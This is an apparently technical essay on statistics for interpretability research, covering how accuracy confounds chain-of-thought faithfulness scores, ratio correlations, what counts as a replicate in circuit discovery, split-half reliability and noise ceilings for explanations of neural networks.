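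The raw measure did not distinguish between a model that knew the answer and one that habitually chose the same letter. On a set of easy science questions, Pythia with 70 million parameters kept its answer 99% of the time, and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did so 91% of the time. Llama was right on about 91% of the questions, so it often knew the answer in advance. Pythia was right on only about 26%, close to random guessing, and kept its answers because it nearly always chose the same letter.

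To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues asked each question again without written reasoning, but with the answer options in a different order. They measured how often the model chose the same letter as before, and divided the raw score by that share:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by written reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

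Before this correction, the score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025). Afterwards, R² was 0.74. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the normalized score may be a poor measure of faithfulness.

A simple model shows how the divisor can produce this result. Suppose there are four options and a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions. On the others, it always chooses the same letter. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)/4. When the options are shuffled at random, a known answer keeps its letter a quarter of the time, while a habitual letter never changes. The divisor is therefore

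$$\frac{k}{4} + (1-k) = 1.25 - a$$

The divisor is 0.25 for a perfectly accurate model and 1 for a model that always picks the same letter. If every model had a raw score of 0.80, the normalized score would be 0.80 at an accuracy of 0.25, 1.07 at 0.50 and 1.60 at 0.75. The correction would create a strong relationship between score and accuracy even if the raw score had none. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but Bentham and colleagues found that larger models kept the same letter less often.

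They also tried a version that had no divisor and ordered the options differently with and without written reasoning. Pythia's score on the science questions fell from 99% to 25%, while Llama's only fell from 91% to 89%. Across all models and benchmarks, the score was even more strongly related to accuracy (R² = 0.862). The simple model explains this too. If written reasoning never changes a known answer, the language model repeats all of its known answers and a quarter of the others, so its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which equals its accuracy.

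Both corrections removed a real artefact, but the corrected scores mostly measured how often the model answered correctly. The division itself could explain part of the R² of 0.74, but it can't explain the R² of 0.862, because that version involves no division.

### Ratios that share a variable

Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that ratios can be correlated even when the quantities behind them are not. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives an example with measurements of three bones. If we group the measurements at random, so that the bones in each group are unrelated, and divide two of the measurements by the third, the two ratios will still have a correlation of around 0.5. The ratios tend to rise and fall together because they have the same divisor.

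The same thing can happen when researchers divide IIA by task accuracy (A). Suppose the two vary independently across networks and have the same spread relative to their averages. The log of the ratio is log IIA − log A. Its variance is twice that of log A, and its covariance with log A is minus the variance of log A, so its correlation with log A is −1/√2, or about −0.71. A researcher might conclude that explanations work better for weaker networks, even though IIA was unrelated to accuracy.

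Even when IIA depends on accuracy, the ratio of IIA to accuracy favours weak networks if IIA rises less than proportionally with accuracy, and strong networks if it rises more than proportionally.

### When accuracy is part of what we want to measure

So far we have treated accuracy as a nuisance variable, but explanations might really be less faithful when a model is wrong. If so, removing the influence of accuracy also removes part of what researchers want to measure.

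In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied 1,303 examples of written reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Wrong answers made up 39% of the examples but 69% of the unfaithful ones. The reasoning was unfaithful for 45% of wrong answers and 14% of correct ones. Labelling every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the automatic metrics did better, although a language model used to judge the reasoning reached 0.782.

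Angdembay and colleagues then tested the methods separately on correct and wrong answers, which removes the influence of accuracy because it is constant within each group. Among correct answers, three of the metrics had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Among wrong answers, none was detectably better than chance, and the language model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.679. The overall scores therefore hid the metrics' failure in the group with the most unfaithful reasoning.

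Two of the three metrics were informative only when their scores were reversed, a problem that correcting for accuracy can't fix. One of them measures how much the answer's probability changes when researchers delete a reasoning step, and a large change is supposed to show that the model used the step. But among correct answers, unfaithful reasoning tended to score higher than faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover from losing a step.

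The labels could explain part of the link with accuracy. The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and may have been quicker to call the reasoning behind a wrong answer unfaithful. Adjusting for accuracy would then remove a bias, but if wrong answers really do have less faithful reasoning, it would remove a true difference. We can't determine which is the case from the 69% alone.

Accuracy can also have the opposite relationship with faithfulness. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same questions in eight languages and replaced one word of the written reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly required knowledge, this noticeably changed the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English but 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. This is probably because the models could recall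 the answer in English but had to rely on their reasoning in Yoruba. If that is right, weak knowledge causes both low accuracy and greater reliance on reasoning, so adjusting for accuracy would hide a real effect.

Something similar may be true of a network's internals. The models that struggled to close parentheses had sound components that competed with faulty ones. A causal model with a single clean mechanism might have a low IIA on such a network because it is a poor description of how the network works, not just because the network's mistakes lower the score.

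### Testing a correction before using it

Researchers should report how a score relates to accuracy before and after any correction. This would have exposed the change in the chain-of-thought score. They should do this even for kappa, because, as Geirhos and colleagues write, "Kappa corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it." In their four experiments, the networks' error consistency with people was unrelated to accuracy on standard images in two, positively related in one, and negatively related in the other.

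*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) reports this relationship for 45 vision models tested on recognizing objects from silhouettes. The rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency with people was 0.38. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Error consistency therefore measures something that accuracy doesn't, although each score comes from just 80 images.

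The correction doesn't have to bring the correlation with accuracy to zero, because faithfulness and accuracy may really be related. A sharp rise in the correlation is more suspicious, because the divisor may have created part of it. A researcher can estimate how much by shuffling the raw scores among the models, keeping each model's divisor, and recalculating the ratios. Repeating this many times shows how strongly the ratios would correlate with accuracy if the raw scores were unrelated to accuracy.

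Regression is an alternative to division. It estimates how much the score changes with accuracy instead of assuming that the two are proportional. The three Alpaca results for the "Left Boundary" explanation illustrate the difference. Accuracies of 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95 came with IIAs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95. The best-fitting line is

$$\mathrm{IIA} \approx 0.49 + 0.48A$$

A rise of 0.10 in accuracy thus goes with a rise of about 0.05 in IIA, half of what the plain ratio implies. However, three points are too few for a reliable line.

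Goel and colleagues corrected for chance agreement and still used regression to control for the accuracy of the judged model. They had language models judge other models' answers, and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. But more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to capable judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges, so accuracy explained only part of the relationship.

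When accuracy varies only between networks, the sample size for such a regression is the number of networks, no matter how many prompts each one answers. Resck and colleagues had the same problem with eight languages, so they compared their result with all 40,320 ways of assigning the amounts of training text to the languages. A study of four networks has only 24 such assignments, so even the most extreme result would have a p-value of about 0.04.

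Matching compares models on the same or similar items, so it needs no formula. Resck and colleagues looked at questions to which a model gave a usable answer in both English and Yoruba. On knowledge questions, changing one word of the reasoning altered only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. On questions that mainly required reasoning, the numbers were 73 and 40. Different questions therefore don't fully explain the difference between languages. But the models gave usable answers 97% of the time in English and only 35% of the time in Yoruba, so the matched questions may not be typical of the rest.

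## What counts as a repeated measurement

The corrections so far deal with the network's mistakes and with agreement by chance. Correcting for measurement noise requires the score's reliability, the share of its variance across items that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. Psychologists can estimate this by giving people the same kind of question several times, because people rarely respond in exactly the same way twice. If the researcher always records a network's top answer, however, re-running the experiment would produce identical results and therefore a reliability of 1, even for a score that measures nothing useful.

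Researchers therefore have to decide what to vary between repetitions, and their decision determines what counts as noise.

### What can vary

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit for the task about who received the apple, using replacement values from other prompts, called donors. The table lists what the researcher could change before repeating the test. Replicates are interchangeable repetitions to average over, and protocols are settings to report separately.

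| What changes | Question it answers | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Words drawn from the model's output probabilities | Would the model give this answer again? | Replicate |
| Test prompts from the same generator | How precise is the average score? | Replicate |
| Donor prompts | Does the result depend on the choice of donor? | Replicate for the average score |
| Wording of the prompts | Does the circuit also work for other phrasings? | Disputed |
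| Random seed or data of the discovery method | Would another search find the same circuit? | Replicate for claims about the method |
| Type of replacement (resampling, mean or zero) | Does the circuit also pass a different test? | Protocol, but disputed |
| Random seed of the network's training | Do similarly trained networks contain the same circuit? | A different network |

How to treat a failed run depends on the claim being tested. An alignment that failed because of an unlucky seed is weak evidence against the claim that a certain place in a network holds a variable. But failed runs belong in the average if the claim is that the search method finds such places reliably.

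Similarly, a claim about GPT-2 concerns one trained network. Retraining it from another seed produces a different network, so measuring that network doesn't repeat the measurement of the first. Training seeds are replicates only for a claim about all networks produced by the same training procedure.

### Replicates and protocols

Educational researchers face a similar problem with essay exams, because a student's mark depends on the topic and the examiner as well as on ability. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for such cases in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Robert Brennan later wrote a standard textbook on it. Researchers using the theory call each source of variation a facet and estimate how much variance it contributes. If the result should hold for any examiner, examiners are a random facet and differences between them count as error. If it only has to hold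 for one type of exam, exam type is a fixed facet. Replicates are repetitions along a random facet, and protocols are the settings of a fixed one.

Whether a facet is random or fixed can greatly change the reliability. Suppose a researcher scores a circuit on many combinations of names and objects, using one wording and averaging over n donors. The variance of the scores has three parts:

- σ²<sub>c</sub> comes from differences between combinations that hold in every wording.
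- σ²<sub>cw</sub> comes from differences between combinations that are specific to a wording.
- σ²<sub>d</sub> comes from differences between donors.

The reliability is then

$$\rho_{\text{any wording}} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{cw}^2+\sigma_d^2/n} \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{this wording}} = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{cw}^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{cw}^2+\sigma_d^2/n}$$

With invented variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a single donor gives a reliability of 0.50 for wordings in general and 0.80 for the chosen wording. Ten donors raise these to 0.61 and 0.98. Adding more donors cannot raise the reliability for wordings in general above 0.63. Exceeding that limit requires averaging over several wordings.

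The type of replacement is usually a protocol because resampling, mean and zero replacement remove different things from the network. It could be treated as a replicate, since people who claim that a circuit suffices for a behaviour rarely limit the claim to one type of replacement. But if zero replacement distorts the scores, averaging them with resampling scores dilutes the distortion without removing it. The three types are also not a random sample from a larger population. Reporting their results separately shows whether the circuit fails any of the tests, which an average can hide.

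Some interventions involve both replicates and protocols. In their study of how circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues also created altered prompts by adding random noise to the input token embeddings at nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5. Random draws at the same amplitude are replicates, but each amplitude is a separate protocol because it determines how far the altered prompt is from the original. In GPT-2, the overlap between the resulting circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

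A correct explanation often implies that donors are interchangeable, so differences between them can be evidence against the explanation rather than noise between repeated measurements. In the earlier invented network where the supposed location of the upper-bound variable held the finished answer, some donors worked and others failed, although the explanation predicted the same effect for both. Averaging over donors still gives the correct mean score. But if we treated the differences as noise and divided by the resulting reliability, we would attribute a flaw in the explanation to the measurement. Circuits have the same problem, because if nothing outside the circuit matters, the choice of donor shouldn't matter either.

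### Two ways to split the data in half

"Split-half" can refer to two different operations. A researcher can split the prompts into two groups and compare the average scores, which shows how precise the overall average is. Or they can split each prompt's repeated runs into two halves, so that every prompt has a score in both. Correlating these two scores across prompts shows whether the differences between prompts are real.

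Suppose there are n prompts with r runs each. The true scores of the prompts have a variance of σ²<sub>p</sub>, and repeated runs of one prompt have a variance of σ²<sub>r</sub>. Then

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{nr} \qquad\qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_r^2/r}$$

More prompts make the average more precise but don't change how reliable each prompt's score is. More runs increase this reliability but can't remove the uncertainty from having a limited sample of prompts.

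Two invented circuits show how far apart the results can be:

- One has the same true score on all 1,000 prompts, and its two runs per prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. If we split the prompts, the two averages typically differ by only 0.01. If we split the runs, the correlation is about zero, because there are no real differences between prompts.
- The other gives identical results on every run, but its scores on 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3. If we split the runs, the correlation is 1. If we split the prompts, the two averages typically differ by about 0.1.

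Splitting the prompts can also give a reliability if there are several circuits to compare. Each circuit then has one score from each half of the prompts, and the correlation across circuits shows whether the differences between them are real. Here the circuits are the items and the prompts are the repetitions. A report of reliability should therefore always state what the items were and what varied between repetitions. In both cases, each score uses only half of the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full measurement. The Spearman–Brown formula can correct for this.

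How the researcher divides the data also matters. *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (2022) compares four methods for psychological experiments: first half against second half, odd against even trials, and two based on random splits. It recommends one of the random methods, Monte Carlo splitting, possibly with the same mix of conditions in each half. In three of the four datasets it analysed, the results fitted its account of how time and task design distort reliability estimates, and the distortions lowered those estimates.

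The order of the prompts can cause problems even though networks don't get tired. If a file lists all prompts with one wording before those with another, comparing its first and second halves means comparing the wordings. If the wordings alternate, an odd-even split has the same flaw. Random splits that balance the wordings across the two halves avoid both problems.

### How much circuits and their scores vary

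Méloux and colleagues measured how much a connection's effect varies between prompts. In GPT-2, the standard deviation was often about half the average when they calculated the effects exactly, and often exceeded the average when they used a fast approximation. Both calculations give the same value each time for the same pair of prompts, so the variation is between prompts rather than between runs. It is noise only if the goal is to estimate the average effect over many prompts. The approximation also has errors that repeating it on the same prompts can't remove.

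A circuit can be unstable even when the average effects are fairly precise. If an effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its average, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average. But discovery methods usually keep the connections with the largest effects, so a connection just above the cut-off in one sample can fall below it in another.

Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeating the entire search on each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over up to eight model-task pairs. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

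| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two equally large circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under bootstrap resampling. Only one of the eight model-task pairs, GPT-2 on grammatical agreement, reached it.

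The rows are hard to compare, though. Bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size, so the large gap between their results suggests that something else also changed. For example, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task had an average error of 0.66 in the bootstrap experiment but 0.15 on new datasets. The paraphrasing average also leaves out grammatical agreement, a task on which Llama's circuits did badly in the other two experiments.

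A repeatable score doesn't show that the explanation is repeatable, because different circuits can have similar scores. In the bootstrap experiment with Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39, but the standard deviation of their error was just 0.05. Changing the search settings had a similar effect. On the task of completing year spans, two settings for the instruction-tuned version of this model produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections. These circuits shared only three connections, but their errors were 0.19 and 0.20.

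Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that part of this instability depends on how a method scores connections. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each, and compared all six pairs of circuits. A method that followed each connection's activation more closely as the input changed gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from the standard gradient-based method.

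They also searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts with different sentence templates. For grammatical agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost nothing in common across groups. In one case, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" made the model favour the wrong verb form after "The teachers the parent", although the full model and the circuit found for that prompt favoured the right one.

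This suggests that wording is a protocol, whereas the Jaccard index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts suggests that it is closer to a replicate. The results may disagree because Méloux and colleagues averaged the effects over many prompts before choosing a circuit, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher chose a circuit for each prompt. If every dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the averages can agree even when the model uses a different mechanism for each template. It is therefore safer to report results for each template first, and average them only if they are similar.

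*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses the variation between replicates to judge differences between protocols. The study created versions of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject, with 200 test prompts each. For a fixed circuit, it drew two bootstrap samples of the prompts 2,000 times, recorded the difference between the two scores each time, and called the 95th percentile of these differences the noise floor. Across 49 combinations of model and version, the noise floor had a median of 5.6 percentage points and ranged from 1.3 to 21.9.

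If the scores are approximately normal, this percentile is 2.77 times the standard error of one score. A floor of 5.6 points therefore implies a standard error of about 2 points, or a 95% margin of 4 points around a single score.

The study then tested whether a circuit from one version of a task worked on another. A circuit failed only if it scored below the other version's own circuit by more than the larger of the two floors. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits passed in 43, only one passed in 86, and neither passed in 7. Some of the failures were far larger than the noise. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

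However, these floors cover only the sampling of test prompts, not how much the scores would change if the researchers searched for each circuit again on new data. Some of the smaller failures could therefore come from an unlucky search instead of a different mechanism. Repeating the search, as in the bootstrap experiment by Méloux and colleagues, would show whether they do.

Differences between prompts can also be perfectly repeatable and still mislead. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measured how far each prompt's circuit score was from 1. Most prompts of one template were close, but one was off by about 20, even though it had its own circuit. In such cases, the circuit's behaviour was not unusually far from the model's, but the score's denominator was close to zero. Splitting the runs would give a reliability of 1, because every run would give the same result, but the score would mostly reflect the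 size of the denominator.

### Repeated runs of the same questions

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, come closest to measuring the reliability of a model's response to an intervention. They placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before benchmark questions. This intervention changes the text rather than the network's internals, but the effect is still behaviour with the intervention minus behaviour without it, as in many mechanistic experiments.

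Eight language models answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each. The models sampled their answers at random from their output probabilities, so the answers could differ between runs. There were 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and 190 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The extra text often had little effect on average accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average change was 0.0 points. But the share of correct answers to each question rose or fell by an average of 6.5 points. Part of this was noise, because two sets of 20 randomly sampled answers differ even when the text has no effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang resampled the runs without extra text and estimated that noise alone would produce an average change of 2.2 points.

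They then split the runs at random into two halves, each containing ten runs with extra text and ten without, and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other across questions. They repeated this 200 times for each model and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mean correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.73 | 0.60–0.87 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.62 | 0.22–0.89 |
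| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.60 | 0.40–0.90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.50 | 0.23–0.77 |

For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.77, so there were real improvements on some questions and declines on others even though the average change was zero.

These correlations show that the differences between questions are real, but the estimate for each question is still imprecise. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the change calculated from ten runs with the text and ten without has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With all 40 runs, the standard error is still 16 points.

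A low correlation can occur without unusual noise, because a model that barely responds to an intervention has few real differences to reproduce. On GPQA, the correlation was 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.89 for Mistral-Large-3. The average absolute change was 6.6 points for gpt-oss-120b, of which 5.3 could be noise, and 13.9 points for Mistral, of which 2.6 could be noise. The noise was greater for gpt-oss-120b, but the models differed more in how much the text affected their answers.

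Both halves also used the same ten texts, so the correlations show only whether a question's answers would change again with these texts. To test whether they would change with ten new texts, the researchers would have to put five texts in one half and five in the other.

They did compare different kinds of text using GPT-5.4, including web pages, random tokens and earlier questions and answers. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between the changes from different kinds of text was 0.37, well below the model's split-half correlation of 0.73, even though the split-half correlation used only half of the runs. If the comparisons also shared the runs without extra text, noise in those runs would have raised the 0.37, so the true similarity could be even lower. Length also mattered, as the changes from 10 tokens of invented words correlated at 0.59 with those from 100 tokens but at only 0.08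 with those from 10,000. Because the kind and length of the text affect which questions change, they are better treated as protocols.

Mechanistic studies can often avoid the noise from sampled answers altogether. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested models on their own computers, they read the probability of the correct option directly and did not correct for noise. Researchers who intervene on a network's internals usually have these probabilities too, so for single-token answers they can calculate how often the model would give each answer without sampling. Variation between prompts, donors, wordings and searches remains, and whether it counts as noise depends on the claim.

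## Split-half reliability and the noise ceiling

Once researchers decide what counts as a repetition, they can estimate how much noise lowers a score and correct for it. The method comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests in the early twentieth century. Neuroscientists later used it to calculate how well a perfect model could predict noisy brain recordings. No published study seems to have applied it to mechanistic faithfulness scores, so the argument for doing so relies on derivations and evidence from similar measurements.

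### True values and noise

Classical test theory treats each measurement as a true value plus noise:

$$Y_i = s_i + e_i$$

Here i is an item, such as a prompt. The true value s is the average over infinitely many repetitions of the measurement, and the noise e is the difference between one measurement and that average. "True" only means repeatable, so s includes any systematic error.

If the noise is unrelated to the true values, the two variances add up. As before, reliability is the true values' share of the total:

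$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Researchers can't observe the true values, but they can measure every item twice. The two measurements of an item share its true value and have independent noise, so their covariance across items is σ<sub>s</sub>². Each measurement has a variance of σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>². Dividing the covariance by this variance gives a correlation of ρ, so the correlation between the two measurements estimates the reliability of a single measurement.

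Averaging k repetitions reduces the noise variance to σ<sub>e</sub>²/k. Putting this into the formula for reliability and simplifying gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown both published in 1910:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a researcher measures the effect of an intervention ten times on each of 400 prompts. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five, average each group, and find that the two sets of averages correlate at 0.60 across prompts. This correlation is the reliability of five runs. The reliability of all ten is 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75. By the same formula, thirty runs would have a reliability of 0.90.

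The formula assumes that all repetitions measure the same true value and that their noise is independent and equally large. The result also depends on which runs fall in which half, so researchers should average over many random splits. In simulations of reaction-time tasks, *Reaction time task reliability is more accurately computed* found this method much more accurate than a common shortcut of averaging sets of trials and calculating Cronbach's alpha, another reliability statistic. The shortcut gave values that were too low.

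### How noise shrinks a correlation

Spearman had already shown in 1904 what noise does to the correlation between two different quantities. Suppose both have independent noise. The noise doesn't affect their covariance, because it is unrelated to anything else. But it does increase their standard deviations, by a factor of 1/√ρ for each quantity. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

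$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}}$$

The left-hand formula describes attenuation, and the right-hand one is the correction for it.

The left-hand formula shows how large a correlation noise could hide, so it is useful even to researchers who don't want to correct anything. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that the questions on which meaningless text changed a model's answers differed from model to model. On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The least reliable model had a split-half correlation of 0.60, which gives a reliability of 0.75 for all its runs together. Even with this noise, a true correlation of 0.30 between any two models would have appeared as at least 0.22, which is easy to detect with 500 questions.

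The argument is weaker for some models on the 190 graduate-level science questions. The split-half correlations were 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their reliabilities were 0.36 and 0.48. If the true correlation between these two models were 0.30, we would expect to measure about 0.13, which is within the margin of error around zero for 190 questions.

### The ceiling for an explanation

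To apply the correction to an explanation, researchers need a correlation across items. For example, they might use the explanation to predict how much an intervention will change the logit difference on each of the 400 prompts, then correlate these predictions with the measured effects.

An explanation in the form of a fixed causal model makes the same predictions every time, so its reliability is 1. Only the reliability of the measured behaviour, ρ, remains in the formula. A perfect explanation has a true correlation of 1 with the behaviour, so its observed correlation is √ρ, which is called the noise ceiling.

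No other fixed set of predictions can do better. As *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* shows, the covariance between any predictions f and the measurements equals the covariance between f and the true values, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations of f and of the measurements gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(f, Y) \le \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

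The ceiling on explained variance is the square of this, which is ρ itself. In the example, the measured effects have a reliability of 0.75, so the ceiling is 0.87 for a correlation and 0.75 for explained variance. Suppose the explanation's predictions correlate with the measured effects at 0.70:

| Comparison | Score | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 81% |
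| Explained variance | 0.49 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Correlation with the wrong ceiling | 0.70 | 0.75 | 93% |

The top two rows are both correct, and 0.65 is the square of 0.81. The last row mixes the two scales and makes the explanation look almost perfect.

This mistake is easy to make because reliability is itself a correlation between two halves of the data, so it looks like the highest correlation a model could reach. But a perfect explanation has no noise, so it correlates with the data better than two noisy halves correlate with each other. Van Bree and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, point out that the mistake makes the ceiling too low, so models seem closer to it than they are. Their systematic analysis of the literature suggests that this is the most common way to interpret ceilings from split-half reliability.

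One example is *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations*, which compared neural networks with people's judgements of how different two images look. It applied the Spearman–Brown formula to the correlation between two groups of people, divided the model's correlation by the result, and squared the ratio to get the percentage of variance explained. With the numbers above, this would give (0.70 / 0.75)² = 87% instead of 65%, and a perfect model would get 133%.

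*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* also describes the maximum attainable accuracy as the Spearman–Brown-corrected correlation between halves, without mentioning a square root. That value is the right ceiling for explained variance but too low for a correlation.

### A ceiling for changes in a network

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) used a noise ceiling to study whether researchers can predict which problems a language model will get better at after post-training. Post-training is further training after the main phase, here mostly reinforcement learning on mathematics. The study covered two small base models and eighteen post-trained versions of them, and focused on competition problems that the base models rarely solved. The problems were the items, and the training runs were the repetitions.

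The best predictor known before training was how often a larger model solved the problem. Its correlation with the average improvement was 0.52 for one base model and 0.45 for the other. Correlations this low could mean that the predictor is weak or that improvements are mostly random. However, which problems improved was largely consistent across training runs, and the noise ceilings were 0.95 and 0.91. The predictor therefore accounted for only 0.52² / 0.95² = 30% of the explainable variance for one base model and 24% for the other, so the low correlations were mostly due to the predictor.

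The same predictors captured much more, 54% and 58%, when Duan used accuracy after training as the outcome instead of the improvement. Accuracy after training is easier to predict because it largely reflects how good the base model already was. The same problem arises when a researcher correlates an explanation's predictions with the network's outputs after an intervention, because the score then includes credit for predicting what the network would have done anyway. Correlating predicted and measured effects is a stricter test, and dividing by a ceiling doesn't correct for choosing the easier outcome.

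The ceiling can be too high if the same noisy baseline is subtracted from both halves of the data. The same problem could affect the comparison of different kinds of meaningless text. Duan checked for this using only training runs from independent sources. The ceilings were 0.89 and 0.90 with a shared baseline, and 0.80 and 0.84 with separate baselines. Part of the drop may be because the separate baselines used fewer samples. Researchers who sample a network's answers should also give each half its own unmodified runs. If they read the output probabilities directly, the baseline has no sampling noise and they can use it for both halves.

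### Predictions that vary too

Sometimes the predictions also change from one repetition to the next. Spearman's formula then includes both reliabilities, and the ceiling becomes √(ρ<sub>x</sub>ρ<sub>y</sub>). But including the reliability of the predictions is only fair if the explanation doesn't cause their noise.

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained vision networks to predict 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. The split-half correlation of the ratings was 0.50, which gives a reliability of 0.67 and a ceiling of 0.82. They then retrained the last layers of each network ten times with different random seeds and data splits. The retrained versions' predictions correlated with each other at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the network. Including these correlations in the formula lowered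 the ceiling to between 0.74 and 0.78.

One of the best networks had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings. That is 79% of the ceiling calculated from both reliabilities and 76% of the ceiling calculated from the ratings' reliability alone. The higher figure estimates how well the average of many retrained versions would do. The lower figure is more appropriate for a single trained version, because its predictions are fixed and any quirks caused by its random seed are real errors. Similarly, to evaluate a particular alignment that gradient descent found from a random starting point, researchers should use only the reliability of the network's behaviour.

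If the predictions contain measurement noise, the noise ceiling should include their reliability as well as that of the data. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* predicted activity in the cerebellum from recordings of the cerebral cortex. Noise in the cortical recordings makes the predictions worse even if the model has all the connections right, so the study included both reliabilities. Both also belong in the ceiling if a study correlates two measured quantities and neither explains the other. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* included both when it compared how well networks predict brain activity with how well people recognize sounds synthesized from those networks.

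### Scores that noise doesn't shrink

Noise makes a raw average effect less precise but doesn't move it towards zero, because positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the intervention lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on average across 400 prompts. The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.60, and noise raises this to 0.69, giving a reliability of 0.75. The expected average is still 1.0, so the researcher only needs to report its standard error, 0.69 / √400 = 0.035. Dividing the average by 0.87 would wrongly raise it to about 1.15.

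Standardized differences do shrink, because they divide the average by the standard deviation, which measurement noise increases. In this example, the true standardized effect is 1.0 / 0.60 = 1.67, but the observed one is 1.0 / 0.69 = 1.44. The observed effect is √0.75 = 0.87 times the true one, the same factor as for a correlation.

| Score | What noise in the measured effects does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
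| Average effect | Adds uncertainty only | Error bar |
| Slope of measured on predicted effects | Adds uncertainty only | Error bar |
| Correlation with predictions | Multiplies it by √ρ | Divide by √ρ |
| Standardized difference | Multiplies it by √ρ | Divide by √ρ |
| Explained variance (squared correlation) | Multiplies it by ρ | Divide by ρ |
| Mean squared prediction error | Adds the noise variance | Subtract the noise variance |

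The slope is useful alongside the correlation. It equals the covariance of predicted and measured effects divided by the variance of the predictions, so noise in the measured effects doesn't bias it. It also reveals errors of scale, which the correlation misses. If an explanation predicts effects that are all twice as large as the real ones, its correlation can still reach the ceiling, but its slope will be 0.5.

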